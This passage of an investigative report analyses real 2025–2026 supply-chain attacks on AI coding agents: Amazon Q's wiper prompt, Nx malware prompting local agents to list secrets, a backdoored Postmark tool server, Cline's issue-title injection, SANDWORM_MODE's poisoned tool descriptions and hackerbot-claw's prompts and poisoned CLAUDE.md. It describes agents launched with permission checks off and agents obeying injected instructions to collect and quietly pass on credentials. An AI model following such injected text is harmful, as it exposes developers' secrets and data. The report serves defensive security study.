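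A working payload would have put even fewer people at risk, because they also had to start the extension while 1.84.0 was installed and have the command-line agent on the same machine. Withdrawing the release did not remove the malicious code from existing copies. In its final bulletin, AWS asks customers to remove every installation of 1.84.0, including modified copies.

Amazon published the poisoned extension, and an unknown number of machines loaded its code. There is no evidence that any model received the prompt or followed it.

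### Five days without a warning

When Amazon's developers removed the downloader on 18 July, three people reviewed the change, which Bargury found unusual for this project. Somebody at Amazon evidently understood the change was important, but AWS published nothing until the evening of 23 July, about eleven hours after 404 Media's report. In the meantime, version 1.84.0 disappeared from the marketplace without explanation.

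Quinn accused AWS of trying to erase the incident and wrote that Amazon had acted only because a reporter asked questions. The repair on 18 July makes the second claim doubtful, unless the reporter had contacted Amazon by then, but it also makes the company's silence harder to excuse. The Information noted that a public advisory is standard practice and that an earlier one would have let customers check their computers immediately. A former AWS manager told the publication that the poor communication was arguably a bigger misstep than the malicious code. AWS's spokespeople did not explain the delay on the record.

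AWS could have published a short notice on 19 July telling people to replace 1.84.0, without mentioning CodeBuild. It may have withheld a detailed account because it was still dealing with the weakness in CodeBuild, which other companies also use, and the details might have shown attackers how to exploit it before there was a fix. AWS has not offered this explanation.

AWS's first statements were also less urgent than the facts warranted. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that customers could install 1.85 "as an added precaution", but AWS said in its final bulletin that all installations of 1.84.0 should be removed from use. The spokesperson also referred to "a known issue", which Quinn took as an admission that AWS had known of the weakness and not fixed it in time. AWS credits researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences with helping on the CodeBuild problem but doesn't say in its bulletin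 when they first reported it.

The Stack reported that AWS appeared to be deleting the attacker's activity from GitHub, and the account lkmanka58 and its repositories disappeared. This removed evidence that outside researchers were using to check AWS's version of events, though removing malicious material is sensible.

Quinn softened part of his criticism after talking to AWS. In a later issue of Last Week in AWS, he still called the communication by far the worst part of the affair, but he praised the security teams and argued that the bulletin made their work look worse than it was.

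### What the attacker wanted

In a statement to 404 Media, quoted by SC Media, the attacker said the aim was to expose Amazon's "AI security theater". The attacker said the wiper was "designed to be defective as a warning", to see whether the company would admit its poor security. There is better evidence that the attack was a warning than that the error was deliberate.

The attacker seems to have wanted attention, or revenge on Amazon, more than money. With write access to the repository, they could have added code that quietly stole passwords from every developer who installed the update, and a thief would have had good reason to do that and stay silent. Instead, the attacker posted angry complaints under the account that made the commits and later talked to a journalist. According to Red Hot Cyber, they also left a "parting gift", a GitHub link with an insult to Amazon in its address.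 Bargury wondered why anyone would gain such access and "use it to create a scene".

Security may not have been the attacker's only grievance. A complaint posted on 13 July, about twelve hours before the malicious commits, called Amazon Q a fake whose advertised functions did not exist and urged people to boycott it. Someone angry at a bad tool may also want to embarrass its maker, but the complaint doesn't mention security theater. The attack also doesn't look impulsive. On 13 June, the same account had created a repository with code that tried to obtain an AWS access role. Bargury examined the repository before it disappeared.

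The attacker's claim that the error was deliberate is much weaker. It is self-serving, and it came after the release had failed. The Stack considers a deliberate error likely, and the attacker had the skill to make one, but an accident is also plausible. The attacker committed the prompt and the downloader within twenty minutes of each other, and may have had no chance to test the finished extension, because the malicious part entered only the public build.

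The rest of the design fits either explanation. An attacker would have had to hide a harmless warning from Amazon's developers as carefully as a working wiper. A warning also needs to look dangerous to attract notice, which could explain the detailed instructions about cloud accounts and error handling. Yet a prompt that asked the agent to display a message would have embarrassed Amazon just as much. The attacker sent customers complete instructions for destroying their data, and a single syntax error kept the agent from receiving them.

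## August and September 2025: malware that calls the victim's agent, and a malicious tool server

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular build tool, on npm. Their install script stole developers' access tokens. It also started any coding agent it found on the machine and prompted it to look for files worth stealing, but most of the agents refused or failed to do so. Three weeks later, an email tool server on npm began secretly sending copies of its users' messages to its publisher. The server did this without giving the users' agents any hostile instructions that they could refuse.

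### How the attackers published malicious versions of Nx

Nx analyses a project so that developers rebuild and retest only the parts that a change affects. It has about six million installs a week, according to the Nx team's post-mortem, *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025).

The attackers got in much as the Amazon Q attacker had, through automation that runs on strangers' pull requests. One of Nx's workflows (scripts that GitHub runs automatically) checked pull request titles by pasting each one, unfiltered, into a command, so GitHub also ran any command contained in a title. The Nx team removed the workflow from its main branch soon after learning of the danger, but older branches still had it. In its security advisory, reproduced in Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c*, the team says it believes the attackers aimed their pull request at one of those branches.

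The flawed workflow exposed an access token that could write to Nx's repository. The attackers used it to start the project's publishing workflow with their own script, which sent them the team's npm token and let them publish packages to npm directly. Genuine Nx releases had a signed record of where they were built, so the team could tell that the malicious ones, which lacked it, came from outside. However, npm also installs packages without this record.

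The first malicious version appeared at 22:32 UTC, and the attackers published eight versions of the main package in about two hours. npm had removed most of the packages by 02:44, which matches the four hours given in the post-mortem, but the advisory shows that two smaller packages stayed up until 10:20, almost twelve hours after their release.

### What the install script did

The script was in a file named as though it collected usage statistics, and it ran only on macOS and Linux. *s1ngularity* (2025), the first report on the attack by the cloud security company Wiz, describes the script's main steps. The script took the user's GitHub and npm tokens, along with the environment variables, in which developers often keep passwords for other services. It then tried to use any coding agents on the machine. Finally, it uploaded the collected data to a new public repository in the victim's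 own GitHub account. The repository's name began with "s1ngularity-repository", and the data was encoded in a standard format that anyone can decode.

The script needed GitHub's command-line program to upload the stolen data, so on machines without it, the data stayed on the disk. The script also added a line to the user's terminal settings that would shut the computer down whenever a new terminal window opened.

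Some developers received the malware without installing or updating Nx. Nx Console, the project's editor extension, fetched and ran the latest version of Nx every time it started, according to Semgrep's *Security Alert*. While the malicious versions were on npm, opening the editor could therefore run the install script. Wiz found that the malware had often arrived this way and had also run in automated build systems. The Nx team released a version of the extension without the automatic install the next morning, according to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*. The extension's own code was genuine in this attack, but in May 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of it, as Nx later reported.

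### Three prompts in two hours

The script looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q's command-line agent. It launched each one it found, using a prompt and an option that turns off permission requests, as the Amazon Q payload had tried to do in July. The prompt told the agent to search the computer and write a list of file paths to a text file. Ordinary code in the script then read the list and copied the files.

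This division of labour made the agent's task look fairly harmless. None of the prompts asked an agent to send anything, and the second forbade it to open or copy the files it found. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, a later and more detailed analysis, identifies three prompts in different versions of the main package.

| Name of the victim's new repository | Role the prompt gave the agent | Files the agent was to list |
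|---|---|---|
| s1ngularity-repository | None | Cryptocurrency wallets, keys and password files |
| s1ngularity-repository-0 | Authorised penetration tester | Text files that might be interesting, such as notes, logs and settings |
| s1ngularity-repository-1 | File-search agent | Settings files and logs, but no source code |

Wiz interprets the changes as rapid experiments with wording. The repository names support this, because the attackers could have used them to tell which prompt produced which results.

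### How often the agents complied

The stolen data was public and showed whether an agent had written the list, so researchers could measure how often agents obeyed the malware on real victims' machines. Wiz collected data on more than a thousand victims. About half had at least one of the three agents, most often Claude Code. GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches for leaked passwords and tokens, puts the share at a third.

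GitGuardian counted 366 machines on which the script had tried to use an agent, and the requested list existed on only 95 of them (26%). Wiz reports that agents succeeded in stealing data in under a quarter of cases, but this figure may measure something different. Wiz found leaked files in 250 cases, which is under a quarter of its whole sample, including the half that had no agent. If Wiz's "cases" are the whole sample, somewhat less than half of the machines with an agent produced a usable list.

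GitGuardian emphasises refusals and quotes some agents' reasons, such as that the commands looked like an attempt to harvest credentials. Wiz's data includes several other obstacles. Claude refused almost a quarter of the time. Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often. But almost a quarter of the Gemini attempts failed because Gemini CLI stays inside the current project folder by default. Other agents had run out of credit or had faulty login details. In some cases, Claude Code's option for skipping permission checks itself needed the user's approval, which the script couldn't give.

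The Nx attackers' attempt to persuade agents seems to have backfired. They told agents that they were authorised penetration testers, and according to Wiz, that phrase itself led to refusals. In Pillar Security's demonstration that March, by contrast, hidden text that appealed to company policy had not deterred the model.

Even when the agent followed the malware's instructions, it often searched only Nx's own folder, and the script then uploaded the same 14 or 15 harmless files.

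### What the agents added

The agents' searches contributed very little to the theft. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets in the roughly 20,000 files that the script copied from the agents' lists, compared with more than 2,000 in the whole leak. Most of those found through the agents' lists gave access to AI services and cloud platforms. The first prompt asked mainly for cryptocurrency wallets, but Wiz had seen no successful theft of wallet data when it published its analysis.

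A plain file search would have done the first prompt's job better. The prompt specified which folders to start from, how deep to go and which file name patterns to look for, which is all an ordinary program needs. A few lines of code could have run the same search on every victim's machine, including those with no agent, and no refusal, lack of credit or restriction to the project folder would have stopped it.

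The second prompt made more use of a language model, because a simple search can't tell which text files are "potentially interesting". A model can guess from a file's name that it might contain an old list of passwords. Wiz does not give separate results for each prompt, so it is unknown whether this helped.

Concealment is a better reason to use an agent. Security software can recognise code that searches a home directory for wallets and keys, but it is less likely to react when the search is run by a program the developer installed and uses every day. Wiz lists flexibility and possible evasion of detection as advantages, and unreliability as the drawback. In this attack any gain in stealth was small, because the same script stole tokens with ordinary code, shut down victims' computers and created a conspicuous repository in each victim's account. Members of the Nx community raised the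 alarm within hours.

### The damage the tokens did

More than 1,700 GitHub users had secrets exposed publicly, according to Wiz. GitGuardian found 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 repositories, and about half of them still worked when it checked. GitHub hid the repositories at 09:05 UTC on 27 August, according to Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise*. Wiz estimates that the exposure lasted around eight hours, though it could have been more than ten for the earliest victims. The attackers, or anyone else who noticed, had enough time to download everything.

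Hiding the repositories didn't disable the tokens inside them. On the morning of 28 August almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked, and on the evening of the 29th almost 80% did. GitHub then revoked them in bulk, after which about 5% still worked.

By then somebody had already used them. On 28 August an attacker began renaming victims' private repositories and making them public. Wiz counted at least 480 affected accounts and more than 6,700 repositories. GitGuardian counted 10,767 repositories, which contained 82,901 secrets, 11,168 of them valid. From 31 August somebody used two compromised accounts to publish over 500 more repositories, all belonging to one organisation.

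These later leaks exposed far more than the agents' searches had. They required only the GitHub tokens that ordinary code had stolen, so the outcome would have been almost the same if every agent had refused to search.

Many employers didn't know they were affected, because the first leaks appeared in their developers' accounts and not in the employers' own logs. Wiz contacted more than 50 major organisations, and the vast majority said they hadn't known that the attack affected them. Strumpflohner says the Nx team's one critical mistake was that anyone who gained access to the repository could also publish to npm. The team has stopped using stored npm tokens and now requires a person to approve every release.

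### What the Nx attackers wanted

The script was plainly made for theft. It copied tokens and passwords, and the long list of wallet names in the first prompt suggests that the attackers also hoped to steal cryptocurrency. Unlike the Amazon Q attacker, they are not known to have explained the attack.

It is less clear why the attackers uploaded the stolen data to public repositories in the victims' accounts, where anyone could read it. Wiz thinks they wanted to avoid running a server that investigators could trace. They had apparently used webhook.site, a free service for receiving data, to steal Nx's npm token, but it stores only 100 records for an anonymous user. The repositories had no such limit, but other criminals could use the data too.

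Other features of the attack suggest that the attackers also wanted to cause disruption. The shutdown line would not have helped a thief make money, although it might have slowed victims' response. Making private repositories public is also an odd way to profit from them, since a secret copy would be worth more to a blackmailer or a buyer. But the stolen tokens had been public for hours, so whoever exposed the repositories may have had no connection with the original attackers. GitGuardian treats the two as the same group but does not show that they were. Theft is well established as the aim of at least the first wave.

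### The copied email server

Companies use Postmark to send email from their software. In 2025 it offered an experimental tool server, written by its employee Jabal Torres, that let an AI assistant send messages through a Postmark account. The code was on GitHub, but Postmark had not published it on npm, so the name postmark-mcp was still available there.

On 15 September someone using the npm account phanpak published a copy of the project under that name. The copy still listed Torres as the author. On 17 September the publisher released version 1.0.16, which added a line that blind-copied outgoing emails to an outside address. The address belonged to a website that sold Paris-themed gifts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*.

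Koi Security, which sells software for detecting suspicious packages, reported the change on 25 September. It had contacted the publisher, who didn't answer but deleted the package from npm. Existing installations kept working and kept sending the blind copies.

Postmark said that it had nothing to do with the package and that its own service was secure. It advised users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any passwords they had sent by email. Postmark now publishes its server on npm itself, under a name that starts with its parent company's name, ActiveCampaign.

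### How many emails?

Koi said postmark-mcp had 1,500 downloads "every single week", while The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 in total. The two figures are compatible because the package was on npm for only about ten days. Koi's weekly figure therefore accounts for most of the package's downloads and doesn't show steady use.

The number of users was probably much smaller, because the download count includes automated downloads and the publisher released versions quickly. If it released every version from 1.0.0 to 1.0.18, each averaged fewer than 90 downloads.

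Koi used the weekly download figure to estimate how many emails the publisher had received. It assumed that 20% of the 1,500 downloads were in active use, representing 300 organisations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. That gave 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Koi called this a guess, and neither assumption is based on data. If only 1% of the downloads were in use, the estimate would fall to 15 organisations and 150 to 750 emails a day. Infosecurity Magazine incorrectly reported 15,000 users instead of 1,500 downloads.

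The server copied only some of the emails it sent, although Koi and most news reports claimed it copied all of them. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) prints the complete code of version 1.0.18, which contains two tools for sending email. One sends messages written from scratch, the other sends messages based on a saved template, and only the first adds the blind copy. Koi's examples of stolen mail include password resets and invoices, which companies commonly send from templates. An agent could still have written such messages from scratch, in which case the publisher received the full text and any attachments.

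Snyk's timeline puts the package's first release on 15 September and version 1.0.18 on 17 September, so all the harmless versions came out within about two days. Hardly anyone can have come to depend on the package in that time. Koi, however, also said that the tool worked perfectly for fifteen versions and became part of developers' daily routine before it became malicious, and Postmark repeated that the impostor had "built trust over 15 versions". Users had more reason to trust Postmark's name and the copied code than the package's record. The malicious versions were available for eight days, but Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem* reported that the server had forwarded emails "for months".

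Koi called the package the world's first sighting of a real malicious tool server. It seems to have been the first publicly reported, judging by accounts from the time, though an earlier one may have gone unnoticed. Snyk wrote only that it was "perhaps" the first case to receive media coverage. The demonstrations by Invariant Labs and others were proofs of concept, whereas anyone could have downloaded this server by mistake. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, also lists the package as malicious from version 1.0.16 onward.

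The package was published and would have copied the messages of anyone who used the affected tool, but none of Koi, Snyk or Postmark identified a victim.

### Nothing for the agent to refuse

The agent had no part in the decision to send blind copies, although The Stack reported that the added line "told agents" to do so. When a user asked for an email, the model supplied the recipient, subject and text. The server's code then assembled the message, filled in the blind-copy field and passed it to Postmark. Afterwards, the model received a confirmation that named only the intended recipient.

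Training a model to refuse malicious requests can't help here, because every request the model received was legitimate. Asking the user to confirm each email wouldn't help much either, because the dialog would have shown the right address, unlike in Invariant's WhatsApp demonstration, where it showed the wrong phone number. Snyk compared versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18 and found changes only in the code, so a client that stored a fingerprint of the tool's description, as Invariant recommended, would have detected nothing. Herkos' *The malicious server*, which documents a program for checking the traffic between agents and tool servers, acknowledges that the program could not have detected the theft. The copying happened afterwards, on the server's connection to Postmark.

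Snyk likewise classes the attack as a backdoor in code, not prompt poisoning, but still recommends its scanner for poisoned tool descriptions as a precaution. Users would have got more relevant protection from older habits, such as checking that a package comes from the company it is named after and comparing the code when a new version appears. Postmark's customers could also find the extra address in their email logs.

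The same line in an ordinary email library would have stolen messages just as well. An agent mainly makes the theft harder to notice, because it can send many emails that nobody reviews.

### What the publisher wanted

Snyk concluded that the publisher had built the backdoor to harvest emails, and there is good evidence for this. The publisher used the name of a well-known service, kept the added line through several releases and didn't tell users about it. When Koi asked for an explanation, the publisher didn't reply and deleted the package.

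But a professional thief would probably have hidden his identity better. According to Koi, the account belonged to a software engineer in Paris who used his real name and had a profile full of legitimate projects, including 31 other packages on npm. The blind copies went to an address that contained part of his account name, at a website that Koi thought was another of his side projects, so anyone who looked at the code could have traced it to him.

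An innocent explanation is possible. A developer might adapt Postmark's server for his own shop, add a blind copy to keep a record of his messages, and publish the result without thinking about other users. The rapid releases would fit someone who was tinkering, as would the harmless reply-address setting that Snyk found added next to the blind copy. He could then have deleted the package in a panicked attempt to correct the mistake.

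Koi speculated that the developer had money trouble or got an offer they couldn't refuse, but acknowledged that nobody could know. It didn't report that anyone had read the emails, sold them or used a password found in them. Theft is still the more likely explanation, mainly because Koi's inquiry went unanswered, but the evidence for it is weaker than in the Nx attack, where the script searched for secrets by name.

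## February and March 2026: hijacked releases and planted tool servers

On 17 February 2026 somebody used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding agent, on npm. Installing it also installed a second agent, OpenClaw. The token had probably leaked through a third agent, which Cline's maintainers used to sort incoming bug reports. The same month, attackers published npm packages that added a rogue tool server to developers' settings. They also published a hijacked editor extension that sent prompts to five agents. The campaign behind the extension also included a poisoned CLAUDE.md file, which Claude recognised and refused to follow.

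### The agent that sorted Cline's bug reports

Cline's maintainers added the sorting agent on 21 December 2025. Whenever someone opened an issue (a bug report or request) in the project's GitHub repository, a workflow started Claude Code to read it and write a first response. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the workflow's settings let Claude run shell commands.

The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed that Cline's workflow pasted each issue's title directly into a prompt for Claude, which could run commands (*Clinejection*, 2026). This turned out to be almost as dangerous as pasting titles into a command, as Nx's workflow had done.

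Khan tested this in a copy of the repository. His issue title imitated an error message and told Claude to install a helper package before continuing. The package's address began with the name of Cline's own repository, but GitHub also accepts such addresses for commits in other people's copies. The package contained an install script, so its code ran before Claude could inspect it. Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many attempts he made.

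The workflow could only read the repository's code, and the only secret it could access directly was a key for Anthropic's service. A different workflow, which built a test release every night, held the publishing tokens. But the two workflows shared a cache, where GitHub keeps downloaded files for reuse. Code running in the first workflow could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine files, then save altered ones under the same names. The nightly workflow would load the altered files and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing tokens.

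GitHub had made this easier in November 2025, when it began deleting surplus cache files immediately instead of once a day. The tokens for test releases could also publish ordinary releases, because npm and the editor marketplaces don't distinguish between the two. Khan tried only the first step in his copy of Cline's repository, but he had used the cache technique successfully in other projects.

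The model's part in this chain was small. It had to follow one sentence, and ordinary code could do everything else.

### What connects the flaw to version 2.3.0

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and sent several reminders, but got no useful answer. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within half an hour. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account, says the maintainers also replaced their publishing tokens but deleted the wrong npm token, leaving the exposed one active. The npm management page they had checked showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one.

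| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 January | Khan tests injected titles in a public copy of the repository |
| 28 January, 03:51 | An account called glthub-actions opens an issue with an injected title in Cline's real repository |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly releases fail in an unusual way |
| 9 February | Khan publishes, and Cline removes the agent |
| 10 February | An anonymous email to Khan claims that its sender has working npm and Open VSX tokens for Cline |
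| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old tokens |
| 17 February, 11:26 | Somebody publishes version 2.3.0 |
| 17 February, 19:23 | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0 |

Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that an unknown actor "exploited the same flaw" eight days after Khan's disclosure. This can't be literally true, since the agent had already been gone for eight days. If the flaw did expose the token, the token was stolen while the agent was still running.

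Michael Bargury, who had reconstructed the Amazon Q attack, found evidence of an earlier attempt. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) describes how he recovered the deleted issue of 28 January from a public archive of GitHub activity. The issue's title closely resembles the ones in Khan's tests, and Khan confirmed that his test repository had been public until recently. Somebody apparently found the flaw by watching Khan, who was trying to report it. The issue was open for about five minutes before its title changed to "user error", and the same account opened more test issues over the next few days.

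The failed nightly releases fit this explanation. Khan recognised in them a typical sign of Cacheract, a cache-poisoning tool he had published. The anonymous email also fits, because its sender correctly claimed that the npm token still worked when Cline believed it did not.

It is well established that the agent was vulnerable, that somebody attacked it in the real repository, and that the publisher of 2.3.0 used a token Cline had failed to revoke. No published log shows the real agent following the instructions injected in the issue title, and nothing directly links the account that opened the issue to the person who published the release. Bargury attributes both the issue and the release to glthub-actions with high confidence, but his timeline contains no activity by that account after January. Khan writes only that the publisher was "presumably" someone who had exploited the same flaw.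 Khan's wording is safer, though there is little evidence for any other explanation.

### Why the damage was small

Version 2.3.0 differed from the previous release only in its version number and an added install script, which fetched the latest version of OpenClaw. Rizwan reports that the agent program was identical. OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source project, and installing it doesn't start its background service, as Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026). Victims therefore had an unwanted program on their machines, but it wasn't running.

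StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm releases, detected the change 14 minutes after publication. Likhith (2026), writing for the company, reports about 4,000 downloads in roughly eight hours, some of them probably automated. Cline's editor extensions, which have far more users, were not involved.

Cline rated the breach low severity, but Bargury thought it deserved the highest rating. Low impact is a fair description of what happened to users, but Bargury's view is more convincing as a judgement of the security failure, because whoever held the token could have published any code under Cline's name. Cline has since removed its AI sorting workflows and stopped using permanent npm tokens. Rizwan concedes that giving a model shell access while it reads strangers' text amounts to giving every GitHub user shell access.

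Nobody has claimed responsibility or explained the choice of OpenClaw. Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter demonstrating the flaw. The day before the issue appeared, glthub-actions had attacked a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. The harmless payload is also consistent with Bargury's explanation. If the anonymous emailer's claim was true, the thief may have had several days before 9 February to replace Cline's editor extension and chose not to.

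But a researcher normally warns the owner and avoids involving real users. This person put unwanted software on strangers' computers, and the name glthub-actions is easily mistaken for that of GitHub's own automation account. Even so, an irresponsible demonstration explains the payload best and is more likely than a failed theft.

Attackers have kept trying this approach. In June 2026 Microsoft (2026) described someone testing issues that contained injected instructions on another project's agent, which could read the code and open pull requests. The actor requested a "diagnostic telemetry" feature and gave the agent a precise sequence of steps. Microsoft believes the actor was using a copy of a large documentation project to find out which prompts worked before disclosing or exploiting them.

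### SANDWORM_MODE plants a tool server

In the same month as the Cline release, Socket, a company that scans packages for malware, reported a campaign it called SANDWORM_MODE after a setting in the code. The campaign involved 19 npm packages under two publisher names, and CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) repeated that count in July. Most had names that a developer might type by mistake, such as suport-color for supports-color, and three imitated Claude or Claude Code. Ordinary code spread the malware by using stolen credentials to add it to victims' packages and repositories.

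Raj (2026), in *SANDWORM_MODE*, an analysis for Endor Labs, took the malware apart. When a program loads one of the packages, hidden code first collects npm and GitHub tokens, passwords and cryptocurrency keys. Then it waits. Security companies often test suspicious software by running it in isolation for a short time, typically 30 to 120 seconds, so a longer delay keeps the remaining functions out of their results. After the delay, the malware decrypts a second stage, which includes the module that plants the tool server. The module works as follows:

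1. It writes the server's program into a hidden folder whose name suggests a set of developer utilities.
2. It looks for the settings files of Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Continue and Windsurf.
3. In each file it finds, it adds the new server to the list of tool servers, beside any that the developer already uses.
4. The server offers the agent three harmless-looking tools. Each description ends with the same hidden instruction, which presents the collection of SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets as preparation for using the tool.
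5. If the model obeys, it passes the secrets to the tool in a field called "context" and doesn't mention this to the user.
6. The server saves what it receives in a file on the victim's computer.

This closely follows the tool poisoning that Invariant Labs had demonstrated the previous April, including the extra field for the stolen data. The main difference is that Invariant's user had to connect the malicious server, whereas SANDWORM_MODE connects it without the user's approval. The trust prompt offers little protection because it covers the settings of a project folder, and the malware changes the user's personal settings. The agent program might still prompt the user before reading a key or calling the tool.

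The attack seems to end once the collected data is saved to a file. The server has no function for sending data over the network, and Raj found no code in either stage that retrieves the file. The malware has a module for sending stolen data to the attacker, but it runs before the module that plants the server. Anything the agent collected would have stayed on the victim's machine until some later program fetched it.

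Raj's analysis shows that attackers published working code for planting the server, and that the server carried instructions for stealing secrets. It doesn't identify any developer whose agent read or followed those instructions, although Raj concludes that his investigation confirms "active exploitation" in which prompt injection extracts secrets. Despite the delay, Endor Labs' scanner flagged the packages within two to five minutes of publication because of their large blocks of scrambled code and misspelled names. npm has since removed them all.

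The attacker may not have needed the agent. Raj describes stealing SSH and cloud keys as the agent's task, but he also lists those keys among the data the sending module transmits. If ordinary code could already take them, the planted server mainly offered a way to collect new secrets later. It would remain in the agent's settings after the developer deleted the package, and the agent's requests to read files might look like normal work.

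### The functions that were switched off

SANDWORM_MODE also contains a destructive function, which the attacker had disabled in every sample Raj examined. Another disabled function would have used a language model running on the victim's machine to rewrite the malware, which could make copies harder for scanners to recognise.

Raj suggests that the attacker was saving the destructive function for a later phase, or meant it as a deterrent or leverage. A deterrent works only if victims know about it, and he reports no threat to any of them. A later phase is possible, but destroying a developer's machine would also stop the hooks that the malware installs there, which send the attacker fresh npm tokens whenever the developer commits or uploads code.

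It is at least as plausible that somebody was still developing the toolkit. The tool server collects secrets that nothing retrieves, and an earlier version of suport-color loaded its hidden code more obviously than a later one. Several settings, including the name of the package used for spreading, can be changed without rewriting the program. Unfinished work doesn't explain why the developer wanted a destructive function, though. The purpose of the working parts is much clearer, since they steal passwords and cryptocurrency keys.

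SANDWORM_MODE shares several methods with Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading 2025 attack on npm. SC Media reported that Socket could not determine whether the same people were behind both attacks or someone had copied the earlier one.

### hackerbot-claw and the theft of Trivy's tokens

On 20 February 2026 an account called hackerbot-claw appeared on GitHub. Its owner described it as an autonomous security research agent powered by Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations. Sharma (2026) reports in *hackerbot-claw*, StepSecurity's report on the campaign, that the account attacked at least seven repositories within about ten days, including projects belonging to Microsoft and DataDog. Sharma states in one place that the attacker ran code in at least four of them, and in another at least six.

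Most of these attacks used ordinary code. The attacker proposed changes with commands hidden in scripts, file names or branch names, and the projects' workflows ran them. The worst damage was to Trivy, a widely used vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security. One of Trivy's workflows loaded a setup step from the attacker's pull request, despite a comment there that it never executed such code. On 28 February the attacker used this to steal a powerful access token. Somebody then defaced the project's front page, made the repository private and deleted years of releases.

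Cohen's *Hackerbot-Claw* (2026), Pillar Security's analysis, explains that the stolen token also led to the credentials for publishing Trivy's editor extension. Two malicious versions, 1.8.12 and 1.8.13, appeared on Open VSX, a marketplace for editors related to Visual Studio Code. Socket's report, van der Zee and Burckhardt's *Unauthorized AI Agent Execution Code Published to OpenVSX*, confirms that both contained code absent from the public repository. NVD's *CVE-2026-28353*, the official US record of the flaw, mentions only 1.8.12, but OSV's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026) lists both versions and describes 1.8.13 as a refinement.

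Stéphane Robert's blog, relaying Socket's findings, dates the versions to 27 and 28 February. Cohen says the token was stolen shortly before 04:00 UTC on the 28th. The accounts agree only if the 27 February date is in American time, where it was still the evening of the 27th.

### Two prompts for five agents

Whenever a developer opened a project, the malicious extension tried to start Claude, Codex, Gemini, Copilot and Amazon's Kiro. It used options that turned off each program's permission requests and hid the output. If an agent wasn't installed, the extension moved on to the next. The Nx malware had started agents in the same way, but only to list files. The Trivy extension also prompted agents to collect the secrets and send them out.

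The prompt in 1.8.12 was about 2,000 words long. Cohen reports that it cast the model as a "forensic analysis agent" investigating misconduct. The agent was to gather keys, tokens and financial data, find every way of sending messages from the machine, including email, Slack and whistleblower hotlines, and use them all. The prompt cited financial and privacy laws and presented refusal as obstruction of an investigation.

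This makes little sense as a plan for theft, because the channels Cohen lists belonged to the victim or to outside organisations, and none clearly led back to the attacker. An agent that followed the instructions might have sent a company's passwords to the company's own staff and a regulator. That would have been a serious leak, but the attacker would not necessarily have profited from it.

The shorter prompt in 1.8.13 was more practical. It told the agent to write its findings to a report and upload the report to a new repository, posture-report-trivy, in the developer's GitHub account. If the repository was public, the attacker could find it by searching for the name, as anyone could find the Nx victims' data. The upload would also look like normal use of GitHub.

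Nobody appears to have found such a repository in public. Cohen suggests that either no victim installed 1.8.13 or the data left through one of the channels in the earlier prompt. The agents may also have refused or failed, a possibility that Cohen omits and the Nx attack makes quite likely. Cohen writes that agents in permissive modes don't evaluate whether a claim of authority is legitimate, but many agents on Nx victims' machines refused even with permission checks turned off. Turning off those checks changes what the surrounding program allows, but the model can still decline.

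The number of people who installed either version is unknown, and none of the reports identifies an agent that followed the prompts or a developer who lost data because of them.

### Who was behind hackerbot-claw?

Sharma calls the attacker an autonomous bot. Cohen also finds strong signs of automation, such as an 11-second gap between copying a repository and uploading the first change. But he concludes that a person chose the targets and used a language model to carry out the attacks. Someone had started the account's own workflows by hand ten times, in four sessions that resemble a person's working hours. Shortly after the Trivy theft, the account also began updating its public profile less often, which looks like a person's decision to attract less attention. This evidence makes a fully autonomous attacker unlikely, but it doesn't show how much the model decided during the attacks.

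The claim to be doing security research is harder to believe. In a message on Trivy's defaced front page, the attacker boasted of having revoked a token with too many permissions and said the owner was now safe. Deleting releases and prompting strangers' agents to gather their passwords go well beyond a demonstration, though some of the earlier attacks could pass for one. If the same person published the extension, which the shared token makes likely, theft or disruption was at least part of the aim. The donation wallets never received a payment.

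### Claude refuses a poisoned CLAUDE.md

About two hours after the Trivy theft, hackerbot-claw tried to manipulate a coding agent directly. It targeted ambient-code/platform, a project that used Claude Code to review pull requests automatically. The attacker submitted a pull request that replaced the project's 109-line CLAUDE.md with instructions for Claude to add a comment to the README, commit the change and post a false approval. The workflow loaded the attacker's version of the file and told Claude to read it as the project's main instructions.

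Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the file as a prompt injection and posted a public warning instead of following its instructions. By Cohen's count, the review took 82 seconds. Twelve minutes later the attacker tried again, with the instructions rewritten as ordinary review guidelines. Claude refused again and advised the maintainers not to merge the change. Sharma found Claude's reasoning in GitHub's job summary, which records that Claude noticed the file in its context was the new, malicious version.

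This is good evidence that a model can recognise a poisoned rule file in a real attack, even when the surrounding program presents the file as trusted. The log shows that Claude read the instructions and rejected them, so the attack didn't fail for a technical reason. Cohen calls Claude the only defence in the campaign that stopped an attack at the point of execution.

Claude's refusal prevented only the false approval comment, because the workflow's tool restrictions would have blocked the changes to the README anyway. The workflow allowed Claude to view pull requests and post comments, but not to edit files or commit changes.

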